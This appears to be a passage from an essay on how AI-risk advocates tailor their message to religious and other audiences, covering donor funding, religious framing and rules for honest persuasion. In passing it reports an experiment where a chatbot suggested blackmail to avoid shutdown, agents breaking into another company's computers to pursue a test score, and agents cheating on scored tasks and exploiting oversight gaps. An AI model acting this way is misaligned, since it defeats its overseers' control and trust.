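Donors pay for much of this persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show that drew 1.8 million views. Green is much less worried than his sponsor, and told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

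The search for an audience can change a message. The video creator Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title was based on a detail from deep in the research paper, which Spartz made prominent because it attracted clicks.

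The Institute's religious outreach, including its promotion of the evangelical ministers' letter, raises the same questions. Funding alone doesn't make a message dishonest, since churches also rely on donations. The former evangelical's objection to the proposed website on Revelation is more serious. Advocates who use a scripture they don't believe in are using other people's faith to persuade them, and a believer could resent that even while agreeing with everything they say about AI.

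Many religious leaders can fairly reply that nobody steered them. Southern Baptists published their principles on AI in 2019, and the Vatican issued *Antiqua et nova* four months before the ministers wrote to Trump. The ministers also asked him to accelerate AI and win the race, which the Institute is unlikely to have suggested. Religious leaders have also influenced advocates. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* defends family and community bonds, which AI researchers writing alone would probably have left out.

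The reply is more convincing for work, dignity and idolatry than for loss of control. When the Vatican and Russell Moore warned about dangers like loss of control, they relied on researchers and chief executives. They were right to, because theology can't show how a model behaves in testing. A bishop who learns about AI from an engineer and then decides what it means for Catholics is still using his own judgment.

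### Is the original already a religious story?

Some critics would say that advocates can't distort the AI risk story by making it religious, because it was religious already. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had borrowed the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypse. These writers find the present world inadequate, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to living there in new bodies, as minds uploaded to machines.

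The philosopher Émile Torres has made a similar charge against people who warn about AI. Truthdig lists close parallels between Christian belief and transhumanism. Christians expect a time of tribulation, and many transhumanists believe humanity is passing through a "Time of Perils". Christians await the resurrection of the dead, and some transhumanists have their bodies or heads frozen in the hope of being revived. Both groups expect a being of enormous intelligence to decide how history turns out. On this view, a preacher who calls superintelligence a false god is only putting the story back into the religious terms it came from.

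The resemblance extends even to people who want to stop AI development. In a footnote to its strategy, MIRI says that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". It wants humanity to build them once people know how to do it safely, so its plan also includes a promised land after the moratorium.

But a warning can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. In 1971 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, said that the fire and brimstone in Ezekiel must mean nuclear weapons. Nuclear war fits the pattern of Armageddon well, and the warheads were real. The loss-of-control argument also doesn't need its religious parts. A person with no hope of immortality can still see that agents pursuing a test score broke into another company's computers. Geraci mainly studied optimists who promised salvation through machines, but the claim that a machine might disobey doesn't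 depend on that promise.

A retelling can also be faithful to a slanted story, since it can still keep or lose a particular point, such as the claim that careful AI builders could fail.

The critics have a better case against overconfidence. One reader of MIRI's strategy complained that its researchers think doom is likely but rarely make new predictions about what will happen first, so nobody can test the theory in time. Another noted that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear before it hits. The early steps of the argument now have some evidence of this kind, since AI agents do cheat on tasks they are scored on and exploit gaps in oversight. There is no such evidence for the last step, from misbehaving agents to human extinction, so an advocate who presents extinction as certain is asking for something close to faith.

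### How to adapt the message honestly

These disputes suggest some practical rules for an advocate speaking to a church, a union or a populist rally.

1. Argue from beliefs you hold. An atheist can tell Catholics what the Pope has said about AI, and then give separate reasons for agreeing. The same atheist shouldn't tell a congregation that Revelation predicts superintelligence. Pastor Hutchinson can, because he believes it.
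2. Say who is paying and what they ultimately want. Parents who join a campaign about chatbots should know if its funders hope to halt superintelligence. Christians who join MIRI's campaign for a halt should know that MIRI hopes people will build superintelligence later.
3. Keep the machine in the story. One sentence may be enough: "The company never wanted its chatbot to encourage a suicide, it couldn't reliably prevent it, and it is now building something far more powerful." An advocate who starts with layoffs, which an obedient AI could cause, needs the argument about gradual disempowerment instead.
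4. Ask for something that would address the danger you described. Soares is right that a warning of extinction followed by a request for annual reports sounds odd. So does a speech about lonely teenagers that ends with a demand for inspectors in data centres.
5. Leave people free to disagree. A reader who commented on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* admired statements that put the listener under no pressure to agree. Soares's suggested retort to sceptics, which asks what they know that Nobel laureates don't, does apply pressure. An advocate could say that experts disagree sharply, explain which side seems right and why, and then let the pastor decide whether to mention it on Sunday.
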